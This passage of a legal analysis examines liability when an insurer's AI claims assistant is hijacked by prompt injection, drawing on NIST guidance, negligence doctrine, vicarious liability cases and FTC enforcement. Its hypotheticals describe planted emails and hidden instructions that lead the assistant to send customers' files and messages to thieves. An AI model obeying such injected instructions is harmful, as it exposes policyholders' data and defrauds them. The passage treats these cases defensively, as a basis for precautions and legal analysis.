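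In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked companies and researchers how to secure agents, including against indirect injection. Anthropic's submission about limiting access was one of the replies. In February, NIST announced an initiative to develop standards for agents. The January request did not set a standard, and the insurer might cite it to show that the government's own experts thought the matter unsettled.

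NIST's security requirements are mandatory only for federal agencies, as Tschider (2023) points out in *Locking Down "Reasonable" Cybersecurity Duty*, though an agency may pass them on to its contractors. A private company can also bind itself, so if the integrator promises in its contract that it follows a NIST framework, the insurer can sue on that promise.

National cyber security agencies have written guidance for companies in the insurer's position. In April 2024 the US National Security Agency and its partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on deploying AI systems that someone else built. Most of it is ordinary security practice, such as strict access controls, testing before use, and monitoring. The 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its allies deals specifically with agents. It warns that a manipulated agent leaves legitimate-looking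 logs, so a deployer has reason to watch for unusual activity as well as unauthorised logins. David C's article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre relays the most specific advice on prompt injection, which is that an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The agencies' guidance does not bind private companies either.

These documents largely agree that a company should limit what an agent can reach, but they don't specify how good a filter has to be or what attack success rate is acceptable. They are therefore strong evidence against giving a claims assistant access to 200,000 files, but weak evidence against the insurer's choice of filter. They also contain so many recommendations that almost every company will have missed some, so a claimant has to connect the one the insurer missed to the theft. Likewise, following all the others helps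 the insurer little if the thief relied on the broad access the documents warn about.

### Whether the duty is knowable

McGeveran compares fourteen sources of security obligations in the United States and argues that they converge on a duty clear enough for companies to follow. Companies accused of poor security often complain that the law never told them what to do, and one defendant in a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called the standard "unknown (and unknowable)". McGeveran dismisses this complaint as "balderdash".

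Seven of the sources are legal, including federal rules for health care and finance, the data breach notification laws of all fifty states, and New York's cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers. The other seven come mainly from private industry. Among them are the payment card companies' standard, a professional certificate for security specialists, and the questions cyber insurers ask before they sell a policy. (If the home insurer also sells cyber cover, a claimant will want to read its own questionnaire aloud.) McGeveran finds four things that these sources share:

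- They judge a company's precautions by the risks it faces, its resources and the sensitivity of its data.
- They expect a system for managing security, with risk assessments, a written policy, somebody in charge, staff training and audits.
- They set broad principles for designing networks, such as controlling who can get access to what.
- They identify serious errors that no company should make.

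The privacy group EPIC has told the US government that there is "consensus or near-consensus" across frameworks on access controls, system segmentation, threat detection and several other measures.

The fourteen do not include court decisions because few decisions discuss in any substance what the duty requires. Tschider collected 163 decisions in data breach cases from 1993 to 2017, and McGeveran counted fewer than two dozen that did. Most lawsuits fail or settle before a court reaches that question. If more of them get that far, McGeveran expects judges to borrow their answers from the other sources.

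McGeveran also defends the lack of precise rules. American regulators can limit carbon monoxide in the air to 35 parts per million over an hour because scientists have measured how much of it harms people. Nobody has comparable measurements for data security. The argument is especially strong for agents, because the same model's attack success rate varies so much from one setting to another that a legal maximum would mean little.

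Hurwitz (2019) replied, in *Response to McGeveran's The Duty of Data Security*, that McGeveran had proved the opposite of what he set out to prove. An objective standard is based on what a reasonable company would have done, whereas a subjective one depends on the particular company. According to Hurwitz, the duty McGeveran describes is subjective in every important respect and therefore "offers no clarity at all".

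The reply is too strong if it means that a company only has to act on its own opinion of the risks. Negligence law has always taken circumstances into account, and a judge can find a risk assessment careless even if the company believed it. But Hurwitz has a point about clarity, because an insurer told to "assess your risks and respond reasonably" knows how to decide whether to buy a second filter, but not which decision a jury will later accept.

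Tschider tries to combine the two positions by dividing the duty into a static and a dynamic part. Static duties, such as controlling access and cancelling the accounts of people who leave, are good practice for almost any organisation, and courts can take them from industry standards. Dynamic duties depend on the threats a particular company faces at a given time. Tschider compares this to driving, where the speed limit is fixed but a driver who obeys it on packed snow may still be careless.

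One of Tschider's examples shows why a court needs both a static and a dynamic test. A company keeps its staff appraisals on a supplier's server. It carries out the risk assessment the law requires and discovers that people who have left or changed jobs can still log in. It would probably pass the static test, because it did the assessment and has some access controls. Under the dynamic test, a court would ask whether it fixed the problem it had found. Tschider also reports that US health regulators already judge companies this way. CHSPSC, a health care contractor, paid $2.3 million after attackers got in with an administrator's credentials. The rule on monitoring logins doesn't specify how much monitoring is enough, but the FBI had warned the company that its systems were compromised.

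One objection is that courts will apply the dynamic part with hindsight. Tschider's remedy is to look at what the company knew and how it set its priorities, but this relies heavily on records the company wrote itself.

### Which view fits agents

The case of AI agents seems at first to support Hurwitz. All fourteen of McGeveran's sources date from before companies used agents, and his argument that practice has converged depends on there being an established practice. Companies don't yet have one for filters, model choice or designs like CaMeL. Two competent security teams could make different decisions about the same assistant in the same month, and a court could not say that either was ignorant of the industry's rules.

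Least privilege, a long-standing rule for human users, does cover the assistant's access to files, because an agent with its own login is another user for this purpose. If the insurer would never let a newly hired clerk open all 200,000 files, it already knew the rule that applied to the assistant. McGeveran is therefore right about the most important issue in this case, even though the technology is new.

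Tschider's division suits agents best because it separates these two questions. The duty to limit access is static, and the insurer could have looked it up. Deciding how far to limit access, and what else to do about a program that takes instructions from strangers, is a dynamic duty. As agents become more familiar, some dynamic duties will probably become static, and requiring human approval for rare, irreversible actions seems closest to doing so.

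### Experts and specialised agents

The care a company must take depends partly on the expertise it has or claims. As McGeveran notes, negligence law requires people in a skilled occupation, such as pilots, accountants or plumbers, to use the knowledge that goes with it. An integrator that presents itself as an expert in secure claims handling would have to take the care expected of such an expert, but a small insurance broker would not.

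If courts demand more from developers with special expertise, those developers may decide that specialised agents are not worth the legal risk and sell general assistants with modest promises instead. That would be bad for security, because general assistants are harder to restrict.

This worry is less serious because the same expertise should make the higher standard easier to meet. A developer that knows insurance claims also knows which files and tools a claims assistant needs. The higher standard would deter experts most where even they can't limit the agent much, such as when it manages a patient's whole treatment. It would also deter them more if courts treated every successful prompt injection as proof that an expert had failed.

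### Statutes that turn standards into law

Some states give legal protection to companies that follow a published standard. A 2018 Ohio law gives a company a defence to tort claims over a data breach if it followed a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. The recognised frameworks include NIST's cybersecurity framework, the payment card standard and the federal health security rule. Utah has a similar law, while Connecticut's protects companies only from punitive damages.

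McGeveran doubts that Ohio's defence adds much, because a company with such a programme could already argue that it had not been careless. There is more reason for doubt when the case involves an agent. The insurer would say that its programme followed the framework. The customer would reply that the framework's access controls apply to software as well as staff, and that the assistant could open everything. The court would then have to decide whether the programme reasonably conformed, which is nearly the same question as in an ordinary negligence case, except that the insurer would bear the burden of proof. The defence also covers only data breaches, so it would not help against claims by the retired teacher who paid a false release fee or the roofing company that lost its appointments.

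Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. But only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so the defence does not apply to a customer's negligence claim.

Many statutes give companies a strong reason to encrypt data. McGeveran notes that every state exempts effectively encrypted data from its breach notification law. Tschider quotes a California statute that lets people sue over stolen personal information only if it was not encrypted or redacted. Encryption would not help the insurer here, because the assistant opens the files as plain text and sends them out that way.

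Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a statute also counts as a breach of the duty of care if legislators meant the statute to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. In a case over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott, a federal judge applying Georgia law allowed a negligence per se claim based on the FTC Act's ban on unfair practices, even though individuals can't sue under that Act. Judges applying the law of some other states have rejected such claims.

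The doctrine helps most when a statute is specific. If a statute requires only "reasonable" security, as Tschider observes of California's privacy act, the claimant still has to show that the company's practices were unreasonable. New York's regulation for insurers requires periodic risk assessments and a yearly penetration test, so a customer could prove a violation by showing that the insurer had never tested the system containing its assistant. In New York, however, violating a state regulation, unlike violating a state statute, is only evidence of negligence. The customer would also have to show that a test would have revealed the weakness in time for the insurer to fix it.

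Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. It gave a defence to companies that found and corrected their own violations and followed NIST's AI framework or an equivalent. The legislature removed the duty of care in 2026.

The duty of reasonable care that Colorado removed from its statute concerned discrimination, not stolen files, and only the attorney general could have enforced it. An insurer would therefore be reading too much into the change if it argued that legislators had decided against holding AI deployers to a standard of reasonable care. Removing a statutory duty also doesn't abolish the one that judges have developed in negligence law, unless the legislature says so. A customer in Colorado whose file the assistant sent to a thief would still have to rely on the common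 law.

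## Whether a deceived agent is treated like a deceived employee

Evidence about permissions, filters and industry standards helps a customer prove that the home insurer itself was careless. If a clerk had sent the files to the thief, the customer might not have to prove that, because employers usually have to pay for careless mistakes their employees make at work, even if they chose and trained those employees well. A customer would want the same rule for the claims assistant, which does work that a clerk used to do.

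### Carelessness and attribution

A company can be liable because it was careless itself, as the insurer may have been when it let the assistant open 200,000 files. It can also be liable because the law attributes someone else's wrong to it, and then its own care is no defence. The usual example is vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Judges have justified this rule on the grounds that the employer profits from the work, creates the risk that it will go wrong, and can insure against the cost. All three reasons also apply to a company that runs an AI agent.

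An employer is vicariously liable for an employee's mistake only if the mistake was a legal wrong, such as negligence. Suppose an insurer's clerk receives a forged request that any careful clerk would have believed. She was not negligent, so the insurer is not vicariously liable, and the customer has to show that the insurer's own procedures were careless. If she was negligent in believing a crude forgery, the insurer must pay even if its procedures were excellent.

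### Why an AI tool is different

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded in its July 2026 statement that English law does not extend vicarious liability to AI tools. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the argument, which runs as follows:

1. A company can be vicariously liable only for the acts of another legal person who is itself liable for the harm.
2. An AI tool is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable for anything.
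3. Therefore no company can be vicariously liable for what an AI tool does.

The result is probably the same under American law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the case law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

The argument is valid, but it has the odd consequence that the insurer can reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with the assistant. The insurer pays automatically if a crude forgery fools the clerk, but if the same forgery fools the assistant, the customer must first prove that the insurer was careless.

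The difference between a deceived agent and a deceived employee is smaller than it first appears. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee's actions when using AI, and the manager who connected the assistant to every file may have been negligent. The insurer itself may also have been careless. When a chatbot makes a false statement, the taskforce suggests looking for careless decisions in design, testing and deployment that allowed it. A customer whose files were sent to a crude forger will usually find such a decision. The main difference arises when the insurer took every reasonable precaution and the assistant still did something that would have been careless in a person. This will sometimes happen, because no known defence stops every injection.

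The taskforce's final statement, unlike its draft, also discusses non-delegable duties. A company with such a duty remains responsible when it hands the work to someone else. The taskforce's example is a National Health Service trust that buys a diagnostic tool. According to *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026), the trust could not escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect, though it could seek a contribution from the developer. Mishcon de Reya adds that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

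A non-delegable duty would close the gap, but such duties are rare. The leading case, *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), concerned a pupil injured in a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give prisons, care homes and schools as examples, all places where people depend on the organisation for their safety. A policyholder could argue her data was in the insurer's care, but a court would probably see that as much weaker dependence.

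According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expect US courts to ask whether the company that deployed an agent authorised its conduct. An insurer whose agent was tricked into sending files to a thief would argue that it had authorised the agent only to reply to claimants. That argument does little to help an employer whose clerk makes the same mistake, because vicarious liability covers careless ways of doing authorised work. Whether it would help a company that deploys an agent is undecided.

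### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia made the airline pay for its chatbot's mistake. Jake Moffatt had consulted the chatbot after his grandmother died. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that the chatbot told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused the refund.

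In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It said that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024). A California statute, AB 316, now rules out a similar defence.

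The tribunal attributed only the chatbot's words to Air Canada and still had to find that the airline had committed a wrong. The decision therefore did not make companies automatically liable for their chatbots, although people often cite it as if it did. The tribunal held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). It awarded him $650.88 in damages. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt also had to show that he had relied on the false statement and lost money as a result.

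Moffatt asked the chatbot an honest question and got a wrong answer. Nobody had tampered with the chatbot, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether a company is responsible for words that a criminal put into its system.

The retired teacher's case would raise that question, because the message telling her to pay a release fee came from the insurer's real address but a thief had composed it. An insurer is not responsible for a letter that a stranger forges on its letterhead. But this insurer had set up the assistant to write to people on its behalf, and the teacher could not have told this message from a genuine one. In the taskforce's view, a business can be responsible for a chatbot's false statements if it holds the chatbot out as communicating for it. That seems to support treating the message as the insurer's statement, though the teacher would still have to prove duty and carelessness.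 A claim for deceit would be much harder, because the insurer did not know about the message and, on these facts, was not reckless about whether it was true. If she ignored obvious warning signs, a court might reduce her damages for contributory negligence.

### The Workday ruling

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday software, and all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

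Workday replied that it was a software vendor and not an employer. But the federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one, and in law an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Workday could be such an agent if employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. It made no difference that Workday allegedly did this job with AI, because Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the statutes or cases that distinguishes between delegating to "an automated agent versus a live human one".

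In the ruling, the employers' agent was Workday, a company that can be sued. This is more conventional than the theory PYMNTS describes, in which the agent was the screening tool. The ruling therefore does not contradict the taskforce's view that software cannot be liable.

Judge Lin's reasons may still help the insurer's customers, because she was worried about a gap in the law. At the hearing she had described a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. A customer could argue that an insurer should not be able to create a similar gap by giving a clerk's work to software. But Judge Lin could fill the gap by interpreting a word that Congress had put in the statute, and negligence law has no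 such word.

The ruling decided only that Mobley had alleged enough to continue. Judge Lin dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. In June 2026 she let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. Mobley's complaint is about how the tools worked as designed, and he does not allege that any outsider deceived them.

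### The help desk that gave out passwords

For deception, the better comparisons involve people. Clorox, a cleaning products company, hired the technology company Cognizant to run its employee help desk. In August 2023 a criminal called the desk, posed as an employee and asked for a password. "Cognizant handed the credentials right over", Clorox alleges in its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025). The staff were supposed to check each caller's identity through a Clorox system and notify the relevant people after any reset. According to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification*, the caller allegedly got past all the checks twice in one day.

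Clorox is seeking about $380 million from Cognizant. Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help desk tasks, that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit proceed (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The surviving claims include gross negligence, a much more serious failure than ordinary carelessness. According to Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, the judge saw handling passwords as a critical security function rather than a low-level administrative task.

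These are still allegations, and the dispute is between two companies with a contract. But the ruling makes it harder for the insurer to argue that its assistant only answered mail, because anyone who can release 200,000 customer files also performs a critical security function, regardless of job title.

Cognizant's staff allegedly skipped a check they had been told to make. The insurer had no such check, since its assistant's mail tool accepted any address. A customer could therefore criticise a decision the insurer made in advance, rather than one employee's lapse.

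### Two bank thefts

In American states, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs electronic transfers by businesses, including those ordered by impostors. The bank ordinarily bears the loss if it carries out an order its customer did not authorise. It can shift the loss to the customer if the two had agreed on a "commercially reasonable" security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

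The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled against the bank in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012). In May 2009, thieves made six withdrawals totalling $588,851 from the account of Patco, a small property developer in Maine. They had an employee's password and the correct answers to her security questions. The bank's software gave the first withdrawal a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, whereas Patco's payments usually scored between 10 and 214. Nobody at the bank was reading the scores, and a high score only triggered the security questions.

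The bank had weakened even that safeguard in 2008 by lowering the amount that triggered the questions from $100,000 to $1. Patco's employees had to type the answers with every payment, which gave any spying program on their computers many more chances to record them. The bank had already suffered at least two similar frauds. The judges held that these failures together made its security commercially unreasonable. They sent the case back to the lower court, and the bank then settled for about $390,000, according to Mintz's *The Tale of Two Banks* (2012). That covered the $345,000 still missing, plus interest.

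The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled for the bank in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). Choice, a Missouri company that held money for people buying property, had declined dual control, which requires a second employee to approve each transfer. In November 2009, Choice asked the bank about a phishing scam it had heard of. The bank recommended dual control again, and Choice declined again because one employee was often alone in the office. Another employee later fell for a phishing attack. A thief used a virus to copy her password and imitate her computer, and in March 2010 sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

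Choice had to bear the loss. The judges counted dual control as part of the bank's security because the bank had offered it and Choice had refused it in writing. They also rejected the argument that a person at the bank must review every payment for irregularities. A reasonable procedure does not have to be the best one available. The court revived the bank's claim for its legal fees, and Krebs on Security (2014) reported that this was likely to discourage other victims from suing.

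In both cases a bank's computer system accepted an impostor's order, and the judges asked whether the security around the system was reasonable. They did not need to ask whether the system was like an employee. A court could approach the claims assistant in the same way. If an insurer's monitoring software flagged the mass opening of files but nobody read the alerts, the insurer would closely resemble Patco's bank. An insurer that held unusual messages for approval and let routine ones through could cite *Choice Escrow*.

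The comparison has limits. Article 4A does not cover stolen files, and it initially places the loss on the bank, while a negligence claimant initially bears the burden of proof. Choice had also turned down the precaution that would probably have prevented its loss, whereas no policyholder had a say in what the assistant could open.

### The same email to a clerk and an agent

Suppose an email claiming to come from an insurer's auditors asks for copies of every open claims file to be sent to an outside address by noon. A clerk may wonder why auditors need an outside address, and she can phone them or ask her manager. If she sends the files without asking, she has probably been careless, and the insurer is vicariously liable. If the insurer's AI assistant sends them, the customer has to show that the insurer itself was careless, perhaps by giving the assistant no way to check the request and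 no limit on what it could send.

The clerk's ability to question the request helps only if she uses it. Cognizant's staff could have questioned their caller but allegedly did not. A mail tool that blocks unknown addresses would block this one every time, however busy the office was. A deployer can therefore fairly argue that an agent with enforced limits is safer than a person who is supposed to remember a rule.

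Now suppose the email is the one about the leaking roof. A clerk would answer the question without ever seeing the faint instruction below it, so the insurer cannot argue that an employee would have been fooled too. Installing the assistant brought a new weakness into the claims department, and the insurer had to take precautions that a department of clerks would not need.

The assistant's speed also counts against the deployer. At one minute per file, a clerk would need more than 400 working days to copy 200,000 files, and somebody would surely notice before she finished. The assistant might copy them all overnight. An hourly limit on opening files would address this problem, so leaving it out would be hard to defend.

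An agent can also repeat one mistake many more times. Imagine an email telling an insurer's staff to copy all replies to an outside "quality team". A clerk who believes it and answers 30 claims a day leaks 150 replies in a working week. An assistant that saves the instruction in its notes and answers 2,000 a day leaks 10,000. One suspicious clerk among forty could warn the others, but forty copies of the assistant share the same weakness. The insurer can, however, correct all forty copies in an afternoon, much faster than it could retrain forty people, so it has less excuse for a second leak once it knows about the first.

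The comparison with staff training favours the deployer in some ways. The insurer's assistant does not get tired at the end of a shift, and it may resist fraudulent emails better than the people it replaced. But the insurer can also test it with thousands of attacks before it handles a single claim, which would be impossible with a new clerk. An insurer that skipped this cheap test cannot easily compare itself with an employer who trained its staff well.

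An assistant that is deceived less often than a clerk can still lose more files, because one mistake can expose every file it can open. Suppose, using invented figures, that a clerk falls for one fraudulent email in 50 and gives away one file each time, while the assistant falls for one in 1,000. Out of 1,000 such emails, the clerks would lose 20 files. The assistant would lose up to 200,000 if it can open everything, but only one if it can open just the sender's file. The insurer can say the assistant is safer than the clerks it replaced only if access is limited in this way.

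Even then, the insurer has lost control of one customer's file. If a careless clerk had sent it, the insurer would be liable to the customer however good its procedures were. But if a well-restricted assistant sent it, she may have no negligence claim, because nobody was careless and English law, as the taskforce understands it, does not treat the assistant's mistake as a wrong for which the insurer is liable.

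## How US regulators judge unreasonable security

A customer who has no negligence claim can still complain to a regulator. The main federal regulator of data security in the United States is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. The Act predates computers, but the FTC had used its powers in more than 90 data security cases by February 2026, according to *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond*, a presentation by two ArentFox Schiff lawyers (Freeman and Bowling, 2026). Most such cases settle, so judges have tested few of the FTC's arguments.

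A company that breaks a promise about security may be guilty of deception. Unfairness covers more cases, because poor security can be unfair even if the company promised nothing.

### The three-part test

Under a 1994 amendment to the Act, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
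3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

The home insurer's claims assistant would probably meet the first two parts of the FTC's unfairness test, which require a substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid. The FTC can add together small harms to many people, so a theft that costs each of 200,000 customers $50 counts as $10 million of injury. Customers can't avoid the injury because they don't know which files the assistant can open.

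The third condition requires weighing costs against benefits, much as the Sedona Conference's test does. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, applied it in December 2024 to companies that sold records of people's precise movements. In a statement that Freeman and Bowling quote, he reasoned that anonymised records would still be valuable to advertisers, so the benefits of selling identifiable ones could not justify the danger. The same reasoning counts against the insurer, whose assistant would be almost as useful if it could open only one file at a time.

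The FTC does not have to find a claimant with a private loss or show that the company owed anyone a duty of care. It could in principle act before any theft, because likely injury is enough. The downstairs neighbour and the retired teacher are consumers even if they never dealt with the insurer. The roofing company might be one too, since the FTC counted small business owners as consumers in a recent case against the software seller Air AI.

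But victims may get nothing from such a case. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act does not let the agency obtain money for consumers. The FTC told senators in *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that for forty years, most refunds in its fraud cases had come through that section. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Instead, it obtains an order, which often lasts 20 years, and a company that disobeys the order can owe more than $50,000 for each violation.

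The FTC might not be able to bring this case against the home insurer, because the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 applies the FTC Act to the business of insurance only where state law does not regulate it. The FTC is more likely to pursue the integrator, or a retailer using a similar assistant. The insurer is regulated mainly by state officials, but they enforce similar standards, so its assistant is still a useful example.

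### Wyndham and fair notice

Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they took payment card details from more than 619,000 guests, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham argued that a business attacked by criminals has not treated its customers unfairly, and that the FTC had never told it what security the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments.

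Wyndham warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets for leaving banana peels on the floor. The judges replied that a supermarket that left enough peels to trip 619,000 customers should hardly be immune. A company can treat consumers unfairly even if someone else's crime was the more immediate cause of their injury, provided the injury was foreseeable. The insurer's most natural defence, that a criminal wrote the email, would therefore help it little under Section 5.

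The Constitution entitles a company to fair notice of what the law forbids, and Wyndham argued that it had not received it. A company can demand more precise notice when a court defers to an agency's reading of a statute. But Wyndham had also argued that the FTC had issued no interpretation deserving deference, so the court interpreted the statute itself. Wyndham therefore needed only fair warning that its conduct might fail the statute's weighing of costs and benefits.

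The judges thought Wyndham had that warning. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewall at critical points, rather than a weak one, that it left some customer files entirely unencrypted, rather than weakly encrypted, and that it let some users keep factory-set passwords. The court added that the danger of losing such a case should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham after the second break-in. It also pointed to a security guide the FTC had published in 2007 and to the agency's earlier complaints against other companies.

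An insurer that set no limit on which files its assistant could open looks much like Wyndham. An insurer that limited access but bought a filter that missed an attack has a better argument that nobody warned it. That argument weakens after the first successful prompt injection, because the company then knows from experience what a second might do.

The FTC's guide has no exact counterpart for agents. National cyber security agencies and OWASP have published warnings about prompt injection, but they do not enforce Section 5. Freeman and Bowling report that Ferguson's FTC has withdrawn much of the guidance the previous leadership issued through the agency's business blog. A defendant could use that withdrawal in its defense, although the Third Circuit based its decision on the statute and used the guide only as support.

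The court decided only that the FTC's lawsuit could continue. Wyndham settled a few months later, so no court ruled on whether its security had been unfair.

### LabMD and orders too vague to enforce

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta. Its billing manager installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on her work computer. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with personal details of about 9,300 people. A security company called Tiversa found the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and, after LabMD refused, gave the file to the FTC. The FTC ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect consumers' information.

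In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order because it required LabMD to completely overhaul its security to meet an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness", without prohibiting any particular conduct. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice, and it traced the FTC's standard to the common law of negligence.

The judges imagined what would happen if the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying the order. The FTC's expert would testify that reasonable security included some extra measure, and LabMD's expert would disagree. The order would not settle the dispute, so the judge hearing the case would have to invent a requirement and then punish LabMD for not meeting it.

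An order telling the insurer to "take reasonable measures against prompt injection" would fail in the same way. Its expert and the FTC's could disagree about whether a second filter was reasonable. An order to prevent injection altogether would be clear but impossible to obey. An order setting a maximum attack success rate would mean little unless it also specified the test.

An order about permissions avoids most of these difficulties. It might require the following:

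- While the assistant is processing a policyholder's email, it can open only that policyholder's file.
- The mail tool holds any message to an address outside the file until an employee approves it.
- The file system and the mail server record every file the assistant opens and every message it sends.
- Before installing a new model, the insurer runs a named set of injection tests and gives the results to an outside assessor.

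A judge could tell whether the insurer had done each of these things without deciding how much security is reasonable. *LabMD* therefore gives the FTC a reason to focus on what an agent can reach, where precautions also reduce the damage most.

An order this precise may become outdated. An integrator might rebuild its assistant twice a year, and by the order's fifteenth year the assistant may no longer have a mail tool. The company can ask the FTC to modify the order, but it must keep following the original instructions until the agency agrees, even though the product they describe no longer exists.

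*LabMD* binds only federal courts in Georgia, Florida and Alabama, and most companies agree to FTC orders rather than contest them. But the ruling has influenced the FTC, which has written more detailed orders since 2019, with specific requirements for areas such as access controls, monitoring and staff training.

### Three recent orders

The FTC alleged familiar failures in its main recent data security cases, though none of them involves an AI agent compromised by prompt injection. In May 2025 it finalised an order against GoDaddy, one of the largest web hosting companies, after intruders repeatedly broke into the company's servers between 2019 and 2022 and sent visitors to malicious websites.

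In December 2025 the FTC announced a settlement with Illuminate Education, whose software holds school records. According to Freeman and Bowling, a hacker used the login of an employee who had left three and a half years earlier, spent 13 days in the company's cloud databases and took data on more than 10 million students. The settlement order has since received final approval, as the case list in the FTC's *Privacy and Security Enforcement* shows.

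The other December settlement was with Illusory Systems, which ran a service called Nomad for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. Hackers exploited a flaw in its code and stole more than $186 million. Illusory had advertised itself as "security-first", so the FTC's case against it was partly about deception.

| Company | Failures the FTC alleged | Measures in the order |
|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | Incomplete inventory of its systems; poor management of software updates; too little logging and monitoring; shared servers not separated from less secure ones | Comprehensive security programme; regular outside assessments |
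| Illuminate | Former employee's login still active; student data stored as plain text; a vendor's warnings ignored; weak detection of threats | Comprehensive security programme; deletion of unneeded data; public schedule for keeping and deleting data |
| Illusory | Inadequately tested code; no proper process for handling vulnerability reports or security incidents | Comprehensive security programme; outside assessments every two years |

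The companies settled these allegations, and no court ruled on them. The allegations still show lawyers what the FTC is likely to look for.

### The same failures in a claims assistant

Excessive access is the closest match. Nobody at Illuminate needed the departed employee's login, so leaving it active had no benefit. The insurer's assistant does need to open files, and the insurer could say that a customer might ask about any of the 200,000 next. That explains why the assistant must be able to reach each file at some point, but not why it could reach all of them while reading one stranger's email.

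Ignored warnings would be the most damaging evidence. A vendor had told Illuminate about weaknesses in its network nearly two years before the theft. Suppose a security researcher discovers that a planted sentence can redirect the claims assistant, and writes to the only address on the insurer's website, which is the claims inbox. The assistant answers the warning and closes the conversation. The insurer would then have much the same problem as Illusory, which allegedly had no proper way of handling such reports.

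It is harder to judge what logs the FTC expects. The GoDaddy complaint treats poor logging as a failure in itself, and Ferguson told a conference that with AI agents, "audit trails tell the real story". In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan infers that detailed logs are now a "de facto federal standard" and that companies will need to show who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were enforced. One conference remark is weak evidence for such a standard, and no FTC order against an agent's deployer yet supports it. But a company without such records could not show the FTC which files had gone to the thief.

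The failure to test is also relevant to the insurer, but Illusory's programmers had changed the code that contained the flaw, while the insurer's assistant may change without anyone at the insurer touching it. If the model provider replaces the model in March, an injection test from January is weak evidence of how the assistant behaves in April. The insurer should at least repeat its tests when the model changes, and it can require the integrator to report such changes.

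### How far the FTC has gone with agents

By August 2026, the FTC's AI cases under Ferguson mainly concerned what companies had told their customers. DiResta (2026) describes several in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, an August review for the law firm Holland & Knight. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, but independent testing found it was closer to 53 per cent. According to the FTC (2026), Cox Media Group and two other firms agreed to pay $930,000 over an "AI-powered" service that supposedly chose advertisements by listening to people's conversations. According to DiResta, the FTC alleged that the service only resold email lists. None of the cases he reviews concerns an agent that did something its owner had not wanted.

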